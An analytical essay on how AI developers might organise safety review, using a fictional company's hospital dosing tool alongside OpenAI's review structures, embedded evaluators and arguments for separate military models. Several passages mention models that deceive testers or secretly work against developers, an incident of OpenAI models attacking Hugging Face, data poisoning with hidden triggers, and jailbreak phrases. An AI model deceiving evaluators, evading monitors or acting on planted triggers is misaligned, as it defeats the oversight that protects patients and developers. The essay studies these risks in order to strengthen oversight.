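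Suppose Calder's tool sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms. The model would handle the fault like this:

1. The operating team, meaning the engineers and managers who build and run the tool, is responsible for the risk. It should catch the confusion in its own tests, log it and fix it.
2. Risk and compliance staff help the team and also challenge it. They might ask whether the tests included enough drugs that come in both units, and whether the fix broke anything else. Their head, the chief risk officer, tells the board how much risk remains.
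3. Internal audit does not retest the doses. An auditor might pick twenty hazards that the team's log lists as closed, then check whether anyone reran the tests and who signed. The head of audit reports to the board's audit committee and tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's figures.
4. The board weighs both accounts and can overrule or replace the executives.

The last two steps address a weakness of boards. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. Internal audit gives directors a second source that the executives are not supposed to control.

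The auditors cannot stop a release themselves. If the launch executive overrules the risk staff in March and an auditor finds out in June, the board hears about it after the tool is already in use on the wards. Internal audit is therefore better at fixing a bad review process than at catching a particular bad dose. Calder would still have to give someone outside the launch team the authority to block a release.

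Adding reviewers does not necessarily improve safety, either. As Schuett notes, a board that receives many uncoordinated reports can suffer "assurance fatigue", and reviewers can leave gaps between their checks. Calder's risk staff might assume that the hospital had tested the unit conversions, while the hospital assumed that Calder had.

### Grades of independence

An "independent" reviewer could be a colleague at the next desk or an employee of another company. Two engineering standards define degrees of independence. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines the four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4) that Calder used to choose its failure rates. Higher levels require more separation between the developers and the people who assess whether the system is safe enough. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, grades reviewers' independence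 from I0 to I3. Medical equipment mostly has its own standards, so neither would normally bind Calder, but both are more precise about independence than anything AI companies have published.

| Grade | Who may judge the work | What it cuts | What can stay shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, independent person | Someone with no direct responsibility for the work | Marking one's own work | Manager, budget, deadline |
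| IEC 61508, independent department | Someone from a department that did not do the work | The developers' department head's control over the reviewer | Senior executives, company budget |
| IEC 61508, independent organisation | A body with separate management and resources | The developers' managers' control over the reviewer's job and budget | Chief executive and owner, if the body is in-house |
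| ISO 26262, I0 | A different person, if a review takes place (it is only recommended) | Marking one's own work | Manager, budget, deadline |
| ISO 26262, I1 | A different person, and the review is compulsory | The option of skipping the review | Manager, budget, deadline |
| ISO 26262, I2 | Someone outside the team with a different direct superior | The immediate manager's power over the reviewer | Higher managers, department budget |
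| ISO 26262, I3 | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority | The department's power over the reviewer and the review | Chief executive, owner |

IEC 61508 requires reviews to be done by at least an independent person at SIL 1, an independent person or department at SIL 2, an independent department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. Where there is a choice, the more independent option is better if the design is new or complex, or if the developers have little experience of similar systems. All of these conditions apply to a dosing tool built on a large AI model, so Calder would need an independent organisation at SIL 3 as well.

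Even at its strictest grade, IEC 61508, a demanding engineering standard, allows reviewers to work for the same company as the developers if their management and resources are separate. This is probably the best precedent for keeping reviewers inside the company, although the standard was written mainly for industrial control systems, which change much less often than AI models do.

Under OpenAI's reporting lines since July, a safety specialist who assesses a research team's model probably meets I2, because the specialist and the team have different direct managers. The specialist seems unable to meet I3 while one vice president runs both research and safety.

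### When a reviewer blocks a release

A small model can show why the grades matter. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Calder's reviewer thinks a release will seriously harm a patient with probability p. If it does, there is a probability q that investigators trace the harm to her approval, which would cost her L in earnings and reputation. Blocking the release costs her C, through a lost bonus or a slower promotion. If she considers only her own interests, she blocks when

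p × q × L > C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C/(qL).

Let q be 50% and L be $200,000, so she expects to lose $100,000 if a patient comes to harm. She has found the milligram fault and puts p at 2%. The blame she can expect for approving the release is then 2% of $100,000, or $2,000. Her decision depends on whom she works for:

| She reports to | Cost to her of blocking (C) | She blocks if p exceeds | At p = 2% |
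|---|---|---|---|
| The executive in charge of the launch | $20,000 | 20% | Approves |
| A chief risk officer under the same chief executive | $5,000 | 5% | Approves |
| The board's audit committee | $1,000 | 1% | Blocks |

The fault and her opinion of it are the same in every row.

Suppose a delay costs Calder and the hospital $100,000, and a serious injury does $20 million of damage, including the harm to the patient. A release should then stop whenever p is above $100,000/$20 million, or 0.5%. Even the reviewer who reports to the audit committee is a little too lenient, because her threshold is 1%. Calder could make her sign every approval, so that any investigation would find her name. That would raise q to 100% and halve her threshold to 0.5%. Under the launch executive, the same requirement would only lower the threshold from 20% to 10%.

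The reviewer can also become too strict. If blocking cost her only $100 and she still had to sign, she would stop any release with more than a 0.05% chance of serious harm, which is ten times stricter than she should be. Delaying a release can also hurt patients if the tool makes fewer mistakes than tired doctors. Calder should not pay its reviewers according to how many releases they block.

The model also shows how the arrangement could fail. Suppose the chief executive resents the audit committee's reviewer, and the reviewer thinks that blocking this release carries a 10% chance of losing a job worth $150,000 to her. That adds $15,000 to her cost of blocking, and without the signature her threshold rises from 1% to 16%, even though she still formally reports to the board. Safety reviewers at NASA and Boeing came under schedule pressure despite their formal roles.

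Most reviewers also care about patients. If injuring a patient would weigh on a reviewer as heavily as losing $1 million, her threshold for blocking a release when she reports to the launch executive falls from 20% to 1.8%, and she blocks this one despite the executive. People who want safety work in every team could fairly say that Calder should hire engineers who care this much. But a hospital can't easily check how much a reviewer cares about patients before it signs a contract, though it can ask to see who sets her pay.

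Their better objection is about p, which is the reviewer's own estimate of the chance of harm. Someone who has never worked with the model may not know how often it confuses units. If she puts the chance of harm at 0.2%, she approves the release under all three reporting lines. Moving a reviewer away from the builders makes it easier for her to speak up, but she may also find fewer problems to report. Calder would need to give her the builders' test results and logs, and enough time to understand them.

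### Internal audit at AI companies

Schuett wants AI developers to set up an internal audit function, the part of the three lines model that they most clearly lack. Judging from public information, he found that none of the leading developers seemed to have one. He lists several reasons why a company's own tests of a model can mislead it. The company may never test for some capabilities, and laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Most tests also cover only what a model does, not why it does it, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass.

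Auditors could look into each of these. Schuett suggests that they examine how the company chooses its tests and sit in on discussions of the results to challenge convenient readings. They could also try to predict later test results from early ones, to see how well the results generalise. They would check whether the company keeps the promises in its safety framework, such as a promise to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities. Staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, because a pause is so expensive.

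Schuett would also have auditors inform the board and receive complaints from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may be afraid to tell the research lead but hesitate to go to a journalist, especially if the details are hazardous. An auditor inside the company who does not work for management is a safer person to tell. Schuett illustrates the board's need for information with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of them soon had to resign. The directors reportedly believed Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett doesn't claim auditors would have changed the outcome.

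He concedes that internal audit has three limits. It adds friction. OpenAI had already spent six months checking GPT-4, and an audit might have delayed its release by further weeks or months. He thinks such delays can pay for themselves, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a demonstration. Managers can also capture the auditors informally, even if they are formally independent, so he wants outside auditors as well. Finally, the results depend on who does the auditing, and few candidates know both auditing and AI.

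Capture seems the most serious of these problems, because friction is visible and training can fill a skills gap, but a captured audit team keeps producing reassuring reports. Schuett also tells companies that the first to set up internal audit would get most of the good publicity. He is probably right, but the prospect of that publicity gives a company a reason to create an audit team for show.

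The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. In studies that Schuett cites, it is associated with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. This may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The findings also may not carry over to AI, because auditors have known for decades how to read the records that fraud leaves, and nobody has a comparable method for checking whether a safety test of an AI model is valid.

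*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the subjects of an audit into three levels. At Calder, a model-level audit would check whether the dosing tests measure real performance. A system-level audit would check whether a chatbot update can reach the hospital's servers, and whether the monitoring would detect a run of overdoses. A governance-level audit would determine who can overrule a reviewer, and how often that has happened.

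Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but also the most expensive and disruptive, with findings that go out of date fastest. Governance-level audits cost less, and their findings stay valid for longer because a company changes its committees less often than its models. For Calder, this suggests a division of labour in which the risk staff, who see every update, judge the doses, and the auditors concentrate on whether anyone listens to the risk staff.

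Annual audits, which are common elsewhere, would be too infrequent for the model itself. Gomez and colleagues found that major AI models are released about 110 days apart on average, so roughly three would be released between annual audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. They also see advantages in having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head can see sensitive material such as the model's code, while the specialists see only what their task requires.

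Auditors' access to information is the hardest thing to settle, because anyone who can inspect an unreleased model could also leak it. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit this risk, including secure rooms and access that expires. But an auditor who may read only policies and organisation charts can confirm little more than that these documents exist.

Companies have some legal encouragement to appoint independent internal reviewers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make someone responsible for telling the board whether the company is managing its largest risks adequately, but doesn't specify whether internal auditors should do this. Most companies seem to have little such oversight in place, judging by their low scores for risk officers and board risk committees in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Gomez and colleagues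 also find little evidence that anyone checks AI developers' governance as a whole, rather than particular models or security measures.

### OpenAI's internal reviewers

OpenAI has one of the better-documented systems of review, so the limits of its reviewers' independence are easier to see. Its Safety Advisory Group resembles the risk staff in the three lines model. The group reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends that the company release the model, test it further or strengthen the safeguards.

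The April 2025 rules, in an appendix to OpenAI's framework, leave the chief executive in charge. The company's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Leadership makes every final release decision and can do so without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". In the reviewer model, a member who keeps opposing launches has to consider whether they will be reappointed. The group can still be useful, because it must document its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary, so there would be a record if an executive ignored a clear warning.

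The board is the stronger check. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Under these rules, the committee's reports come from the leadership it oversees, so it needs an independent source of information more than any other body does. An audit team that reported to the committee would provide one.

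Another problem for a hospital is that these reviews concern much larger disasters than a wrong dose. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and Europe, has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A dosing fault that killed one patient in each of ten hospitals would meet neither threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work covers smaller harms, but a hospital could not assume that the advisory group had considered its patients.

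The newer framework also makes outside advice optional: OpenAI "may" consult external experts when it assesses a risk or the safeguards against it. Material changes to the framework go to the board committee, and the company assesses the framework at least once a year. The framework refers readers to the 2025 appendix for deployment decisions, so the chief executive presumably still makes the final decision.

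In November 2026, OpenAI described reviews that begin earlier. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to outside users. OpenAI says its stronger evidence requirements slow releases. Two months before that, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company regards full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

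These earlier reviews partly answer the complaint that independent reviewers arrive too late. If Calder had needed to justify its training data before each stage, a reviewer could have asked about the missing dosing tables while the filter was still easy to change. Earlier reviews do less to ensure independence, which depends on who conducts each review and who can overrule it. For example, OpenAI employees can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, but disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the chief executive if the 2025 rules still hold.

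### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The pilot that followed in November is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a team of six from Apollo Research is working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

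METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within agreed limits, which gives it a real degree of independence. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because its findings about the internal workings of models are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, though he mentions a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

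The limits on talking to staff drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

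If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public.

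Some of these rules are reasonable. A delay before publication can protect users while the company repairs a security hole, and rumours from unhappy employees are not always true. The approved list is harder to defend. An engineer with bad news has to accept that her employer will learn of the contact before she discusses the problem with the reviewer, which restores much of the personal risk that an outside reviewer should remove. The list would probably deter the people Apollo most needs to hear from.

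The assessors are more independent than any employee in one respect, because OpenAI's managers don't set their salaries. But they still depend on the company for access, and an organisation that hopes to be invited back may soften its report. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which address part of this problem. The pilot gives the assessors no formal power over releases, so their influence comes from what they tell the company and what they are free to publish.

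METR's review of an Anthropic risk report suggests how valuable independent review can be. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

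METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only Anthropic's report could have accepted the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason will matter more with each new model, since a risk that is low because models are limited may not stay low as they become more capable.

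## The case for separate models and separate owners

Even if Calder set up a separate unit, put safety engineers on every team or appointed independent reviewers, its dosing tool would still run on the chatbot's base model. The hospital staff would inherit data that other people chose, the faults that came with it, and new versions released on the chatbot's schedule. The same chief executive would also still run both businesses and could overrule any internal rule. A separate model would deal with the first problem and a separate owner with the second, and Calder could choose either without the other.

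### What the hospital unit inherits

Suppose the hospital unit is well run and adds a second copy of the base model to check every dose the tool proposes. The tool proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 uses. When engineers test the checker with deliberately wrong doses, it misses one in 100. If the tool and the checker fail independently, a dangerous dose gets past both once in 100,000 uses.

But both copies learned from the same data. Suppose half of the tool's errors come from something they share, such as a tendency to read "µg" as "mg". The checker misses all of those, and the rate at which dangerous doses get through is

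1/1,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 1/1,980

That is about fifty times worse than the engineers expected. Their tests misled them because they used made-up wrong doses that were unlike the ones the model produces.

The chatbot's update schedule also affects the hospital unit, even if the unit has the right to refuse updates. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that makes the base model ignore its instructions, and Calder repairs the chatbot that night. The hospital unit can take the repair, which voids some of its tests, or keep the version it has tested, which now has a publicly known flaw. It will face this choice each time anyone finds a serious fault in the chatbot. Calder will also want to retire old versions eventually, because each one ties up computers and engineers.

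### The argument about military systems

The most developed case for separating the model concerns armies, some of which already use adapted commercial models. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) covers the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker is at Signal, which runs a messaging app.

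Advocates of separation begin with the training data. Commercial models learn from material collected across the web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of influencing them. Researchers have shown that an attacker can ensure that harmful examples enter such a collection. Developers also pay many people to label data and rate answers, and a hostile or careless rater could make the model worse at a particular subject. A fault planted in either way may stay hidden until a specific input triggers it.

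Companies usually adapt a commercial model for an army by training it further on military data. Khlaaf and colleagues doubt that this makes the model secure, because researchers keep finding attacks that work on many models and get around safeguards added later. An enemy could presumably also practise attacks on the public version before trying them on the military one.

The argument depends most on traceability, which means recording every part of a system and its origin. Military and safety-critical engineering normally require it so that nobody can tamper with a part unnoticed. No AI developer can trace billions of web pages and thousands of raters the way an aircraft maker can trace a bolt to its factory. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may need models separate from commercial ones. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that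 commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

They also worry about information flowing the other way. Developers train commercial models on data that includes personal details, which they scrape from websites or buy from data brokers. An adversary can recover some of these details just by questioning the model, and might use them to find and target people. Calder would create a similar risk if it trained the shared model on the hospital's patient records, because a chatbot user might then extract a patient's details.

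Most of the attacks in the paper are researchers' demonstrations rather than cases of adversaries damaging a military system in use. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the deadliest systems they discuss, which Israel used in Gaza, were not large general-purpose models. They also concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data through its answers. They ask policymakers to find out whether anyone can build such a model without commercial sources, and whether it would be more accurate.

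Their own evidence also suggests that separate ownership may not be enough. If the same attack works on models from different companies, those models probably share weaknesses, perhaps because they were trained in similar ways on many of the same web pages. An army could train and own a new model, but if it used those pages, the model might have the same weaknesses. A separate model helps most if its training data are also different.

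A hospital faces less risk from sabotage than an army does, but it would still benefit from traceability. When a conventional dosing calculator gives a wrong answer, an investigator can find the faulty line of code, but she may never learn which training documents caused an error in a large AI model.

### How safe the model has to be

How fully Calder needs to separate the model depends on how much risk is acceptable. In their 2025 paper, Khlaaf and Myers West take their approach to that question from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks people normally accept in daily life. He put that limit at about 100 deaths a year per million people.

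Starr's figure, applied crudely to a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year, would allow the dosing tool to kill two of them. A patients' group might find that outrageous, while a doctor who knew how many patients already die of dosing errors might consider it a great improvement. In Starr's view, Calder's engineers should not be the ones to settle that disagreement.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. Their argument seems only partly right for a hospital. A tool could make fewer errors than doctors and still be more dangerous, if its rare errors were tenfold overdoses that no doctor would think of. But the hospital has to choose between the tool and the doctors it has, so it can't ignore how often those doctors are wrong.

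Their objection to general-purpose models is stronger. Training a model for every kind of task adds ways for it to fail, and errors can build up when one system feeds another. They describe Israeli forces using such models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, with poor accuracy in Arabic, and warn that mistakes can pass into the systems that select targets. Errors could build up in the same way on a ward. If the dosing tool has to get four steps right, from reading the patient's weight to writing out the dose, and each is 99% reliable, about 4% of its doses will contain an error.

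### Four ways to separate the model

Calder has several choices between sharing the chatbot's model completely and starting again. The table lists them from the least separation to the most.

| Design | Evidence Calder can reuse | Evidence it must produce again | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy of the base model | All the dosing tests, while the drugs, patients and procedures stay the same | Tests after any change, including a security repair | Every later improvement to the base model |
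| A variant with extra medical training | Tests of the base model, as a guide to likely faults | All the dosing tests, repeated for each new variant | Quick access to new base models, and perhaps some general skill |
| A limited component inside conventional software | Proofs and tests of the surrounding software | Tests of the model's one task whenever the model changes | Open-ended advice about unusual patients |
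| A model trained from scratch | Test cases and methods, but no results | Everything else | Much of the base model's broad knowledge and skill with language |

A frozen copy is the cheapest option. If Calder has paid for 30,000 clean trials, they remain valid as long as nothing changes, but hospitals change. A manufacturer may halve the maximum dose of a drug, and the frozen model will not reflect the change. Calder could give the model the current guidelines with each question, but would then have to test how well the model follows new guidelines that contradict what it learned.

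Extra medical training can correct faults that Calder knows about, by teaching the model to ask about kidney function and to write units out in full. Khlaaf and colleagues' objection applies here, since anything hidden in the base model may survive the extra training. If the base model also improves every month and the unit can retrain and retest its variant only once a year, the hospital will usually be several versions behind the chatbot, and its managers may ask why the public gets the better model.

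For dosing, the limited component looks the most promising. The model would only pick out the patient's weight, kidney function and current drugs from the notes. Ordinary software would calculate the dose from an approved formula, and a guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby suggest would block any dose outside fixed limits. A chatbot update could then affect only the reading of the notes.

The guard's main weakness is its coverage. Suppose that without a guard the system would propose a dangerous dose once in 200 uses, and that four-fifths of those doses exceed a fixed limit. The guard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The rate of dangerous doses that remain is

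1/200 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 1/1,000

Even a perfect guard would barely improve on this, because nearly all the remaining errors are doses that would be fine for another patient. For example, the model might have read a patient's weight as 80 kilograms instead of the 50 in the notes. Calder could catch more of these errors by tightening the limits, but the pharmacists would get more false alarms and might start dismissing them without checking. An error rate of one in 1,000 would satisfy a hospital that could accept one in 500, but not a hospital that required one in 10,000.

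This design also suits some kinds of work much better than others. Dosing has approved formulas, so conventional software can do most of it, but an intelligence officer who wants a summary of 400 intercepted messages has no formula to check the summary against.

A model could offer real traceability only if it were trained from scratch and its makers could document where all the data came from. That may be feasible for a small model that extracts a few facts from medical notes, because it could learn from licensed texts and hospital-approved records. A general model needs far more text than anyone can trace. Khlaaf and colleagues said in 2024 that models built for one military task can do it better than general ones. General models have improved a great deal since then, so Calder would have to check whether the claim holds for dosing.

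Defenders of the shared model reply that a separate one would be weaker and less tested. People attack a public chatbot every day, for fun, research or profit, and the developer learns from many of the attacks. A model used by only twelve hospitals would start with just as many security flaws, but far fewer people would be looking for them. This argument is stronger for security than for dosing. Calder could get some of the benefit by paying outsiders to attack the hospital model too.

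### A different boss

None of these designs changes who is in charge. Calder's directors might guarantee the hospital unit's testing budget for five years, then cancel the guarantee in the second year after the chatbot loses customers. The unit's head could protest, but only to people who answer to Calder's shareholders, and the chatbot is worth far more to those shareholders than the dosing tool is.

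Suppose instead that Pellow, another fictional company, buys the hospital business. Calder's chief executive can no longer bring a launch forward or dismiss a reviewer there. If Pellow still licenses the base model from Calder, he can raise its price or retire the version that Pellow has tested, but only under a contract that Pellow can negotiate in advance and enforce in court.

But Pellow has financial pressures of its own. Say it has $30 million in the bank and spends $2.5 million a month, so it can last a year without new income. Its engineers find the fault that confuses milligrams with micrograms, and the repair takes four months. The delay costs $10 million, a third of the company's cash. Calder, with billions in revenue from the chatbot, could easily absorb the same loss. A reviewer at Pellow who blocks the launch may be risking all her colleagues' jobs as well as her own.

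On the other hand, Pellow sells nothing else. One widely reported death could put it out of business, whereas Calder would survive on chatbot subscriptions. That risk should make Pellow's managers careful, unless the company is due to run out of money before any harm would come to light. A hospital choosing between the two should therefore ask who owns each supplier and how long it could afford to delay.

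### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence made independence from commercial pressure part of its founding promise. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. It aims to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and the founders planned to sell nothing else. The company describes its safety, security and progress as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", with no distraction from "management overhead or product cycles".

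At the time, Hetzner (2024) pointed out in Fortune that the founders had not explained how they would cover their costs and earn a return for investors. The company still raised $1 billion within three months. In 2025 Meta tried to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross left to work for Meta.

In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took what the company called a "substantial" stake in Safe Superintelligence, reportedly $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that Safe Superintelligence then had no product, no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion. It planned to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total the company had raised at $7 billion and reported that it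 might soon reveal a product.

The company kept its promise for at least two years, in the sense that it had no customers to please and no releases to rush. Investors paid for this freedom and will presumably want their money back, which the promise allows because it covers only "short-term" pressure. The hard test will come when the company has a finished model, a doubtful safety result and investors who have waited for years, and nothing in its public history so far shows how it would behave then.

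Even without customers, the company promised in its founding statement to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Under that statement, the company itself judges whether safety is ahead. Its finances also suggest how expensive it is to have both a separate owner and a separate general-purpose model. It had raised billions of dollars and worked for two years before there was talk of a product. Pellow could not do that with $30 million, so it would probably have to license a model from Calder or one of its rivals, and inherit that model's faults.

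### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants safety-minded people to leave the leading AI companies. He published his appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), on October 8, five days after David Robinson announced that he had quit OpenAI. Bengio addresses it to researchers he trained and others who built on his work.

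Bengio writes that he once played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He says he isn't judging the people who stay at AI companies, and he grants that they have a real reason to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The companies' chief executives are constrained by shareholders, profit and the race they believe they are in. Bengio rejects the argument that each company must build the technology first because only that company would use it morally.

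As an alternative, Bengio offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in the month he wrote, and he plans to raise billions more. He says LawZero can set its own direction because it has no shareholders to answer to.

That removes one of the pressures that Pellow and Safe Superintelligence face, but not the pressure from rivals. Bengio himself says that LawZero and groups like it lack time because other companies are moving so fast. Some critics of his technical approach fear that it will arrive too late to matter. LawZero also depends on governments, which may be more patient than investors but can change at the next election.

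Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August, makes the argument about rivals more directly. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He does not think any one company is the problem, and he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. If he is right, selling Calder's hospital business to another company in the same race would leave much of the pressure in place. Benton is joining METR, which does not compete to build AI systems.

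However, a hospital can't buy a dosing tool from METR, and somebody has to build it. If Calder's most careful engineers took Bengio's advice, the work would pass to colleagues who were less worried about it, unless so many people left that Calder had to give up the contract. Bengio is writing about the danger of losing control of far more powerful systems, where his advice may be right. Following it at Calder would probably help patients only if the engineers who left built a better dosing tool elsewhere.

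## What research on companies with two kinds of unit has found

Calder's directors disagree partly about whether each kind of work goes better in its own unit and how much knowledge separate units fail to share. Researchers can measure both, and management scholars have studied them for decades, mostly in companies that wanted to invent new products without neglecting their old ones. But these studies measured innovation and business results, not safety, so only some of their findings apply to a dosing tool.

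### Exploration and exploitation

Most of this research uses a distinction between two kinds of work that March (1991) drew in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration means searching, experimenting and taking risks on something new. Exploitation means refining what the company already does and doing it efficiently. The two compete for the same money and staff. A company that only explores collects half-developed ideas and is good at nothing in particular, while one that only exploits can get stuck with outdated methods.

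March expected exploration to lose that competition, because its returns are less certain, arrive later and appear further from the people who did the work. A team that improves an existing product soon sees the result. It also gets better at that kind of work, which makes the work more rewarding, so the company does more of it. People can become so skilled at an inferior method that they never try a better one.

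Calder's dosing tool has features of both kinds of unit. *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2008) associates exploitation with control, certainty and reducing variation, which fairly describes how the dosing engineers should work. The chatbot team's weekly experiments look more like exploration. But the dosing tool is the small new business with slow and uncertain returns, so it has a new business's weak bargaining position even though it uses an established business's methods.

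*Organizational Ambidexterity* (Hill, 2023) describes two main ways for a company to be "ambidextrous", or able to do both kinds of work. In structural ambidexterity, some units explore and others exploit, and a close-knit senior team connects them. At Calder, the heads of the dosing unit and the chatbot would sit on the same executive committee while their engineers worked to different targets. In contextual ambidexterity, each unit does both, and its members choose how to divide their effort. Every Calder engineer might then spend part of the week on new features and part looking for dangerous faults. OpenAI's integration of safety into research is closer to this design.

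Cristina Gibson and Julian Birkinshaw proposed the contextual form in 2004. In their survey data, business units combined the two kinds of work better when managers set demanding goals and enforced discipline but also gave people support and trust. Hill also describes a study of NUMMI, a car plant in California, where the same workers did both routine and non-routine tasks. The researchers attributed this to the plant's high levels of training and trust, which would be hard to maintain in a company that rushes from launch to launch.

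### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

The best-known evidence for separate units comes from O’Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*. With three colleagues, they studied 35 attempts to launch a breakthrough innovation, made by 15 business units in nine industries. The companies had organised these projects in four ways:

| Design | Where the project sat | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
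|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Inside the regular departments and their management | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team | Inside the organisation, but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Unsupported team | In an independent unit outside both the organisation and its hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Ambidextrous | In a separate unit with its own processes and culture, under the company's senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

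A quarter of seven is not a whole number, so the figure for the functional design is presumably rounded from two successes (29%) or one (14%). For the ambidextrous design, "more than 90%" means that at least 14 of the 15 succeeded.

O'Reilly and Tushman counted a project as a success if the new product did well commercially or the company made practical use of what it had learned about the market or technology. They also recorded how the existing business did in the meantime. It held steady or improved in almost every ambidextrous case but often declined under the other designs. When the new product was meant to replace an existing one, however, functional designs did as well as ambidextrous ones.

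One of their cases, USA Today, shows how isolation can cut a unit off from the rest of the company's resources. In 1995 the newspaper's publisher, Tom Curley, let Lorraine Cichowski build an online news service on a separate floor with staff from outside the paper. It made a small profit but grew slowly. The other executives saw it as a rival and had little reason to share the newspaper's resources with it, so it ran short of cash and began to lose talented people. Cichowski wanted to separate it completely, but Curley kept it as a distinct unit and tied its management more closely to the newspaper's. From 2000, its new head and the newspaper's editor met every day to go over stories, and print reporters learned to file for the web and television.

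Calder's dosing unit could have the same problem as the first version of USAToday.com, because the engineers who trained the base model would have no reason to spend an afternoon explaining how the model handles micrograms.

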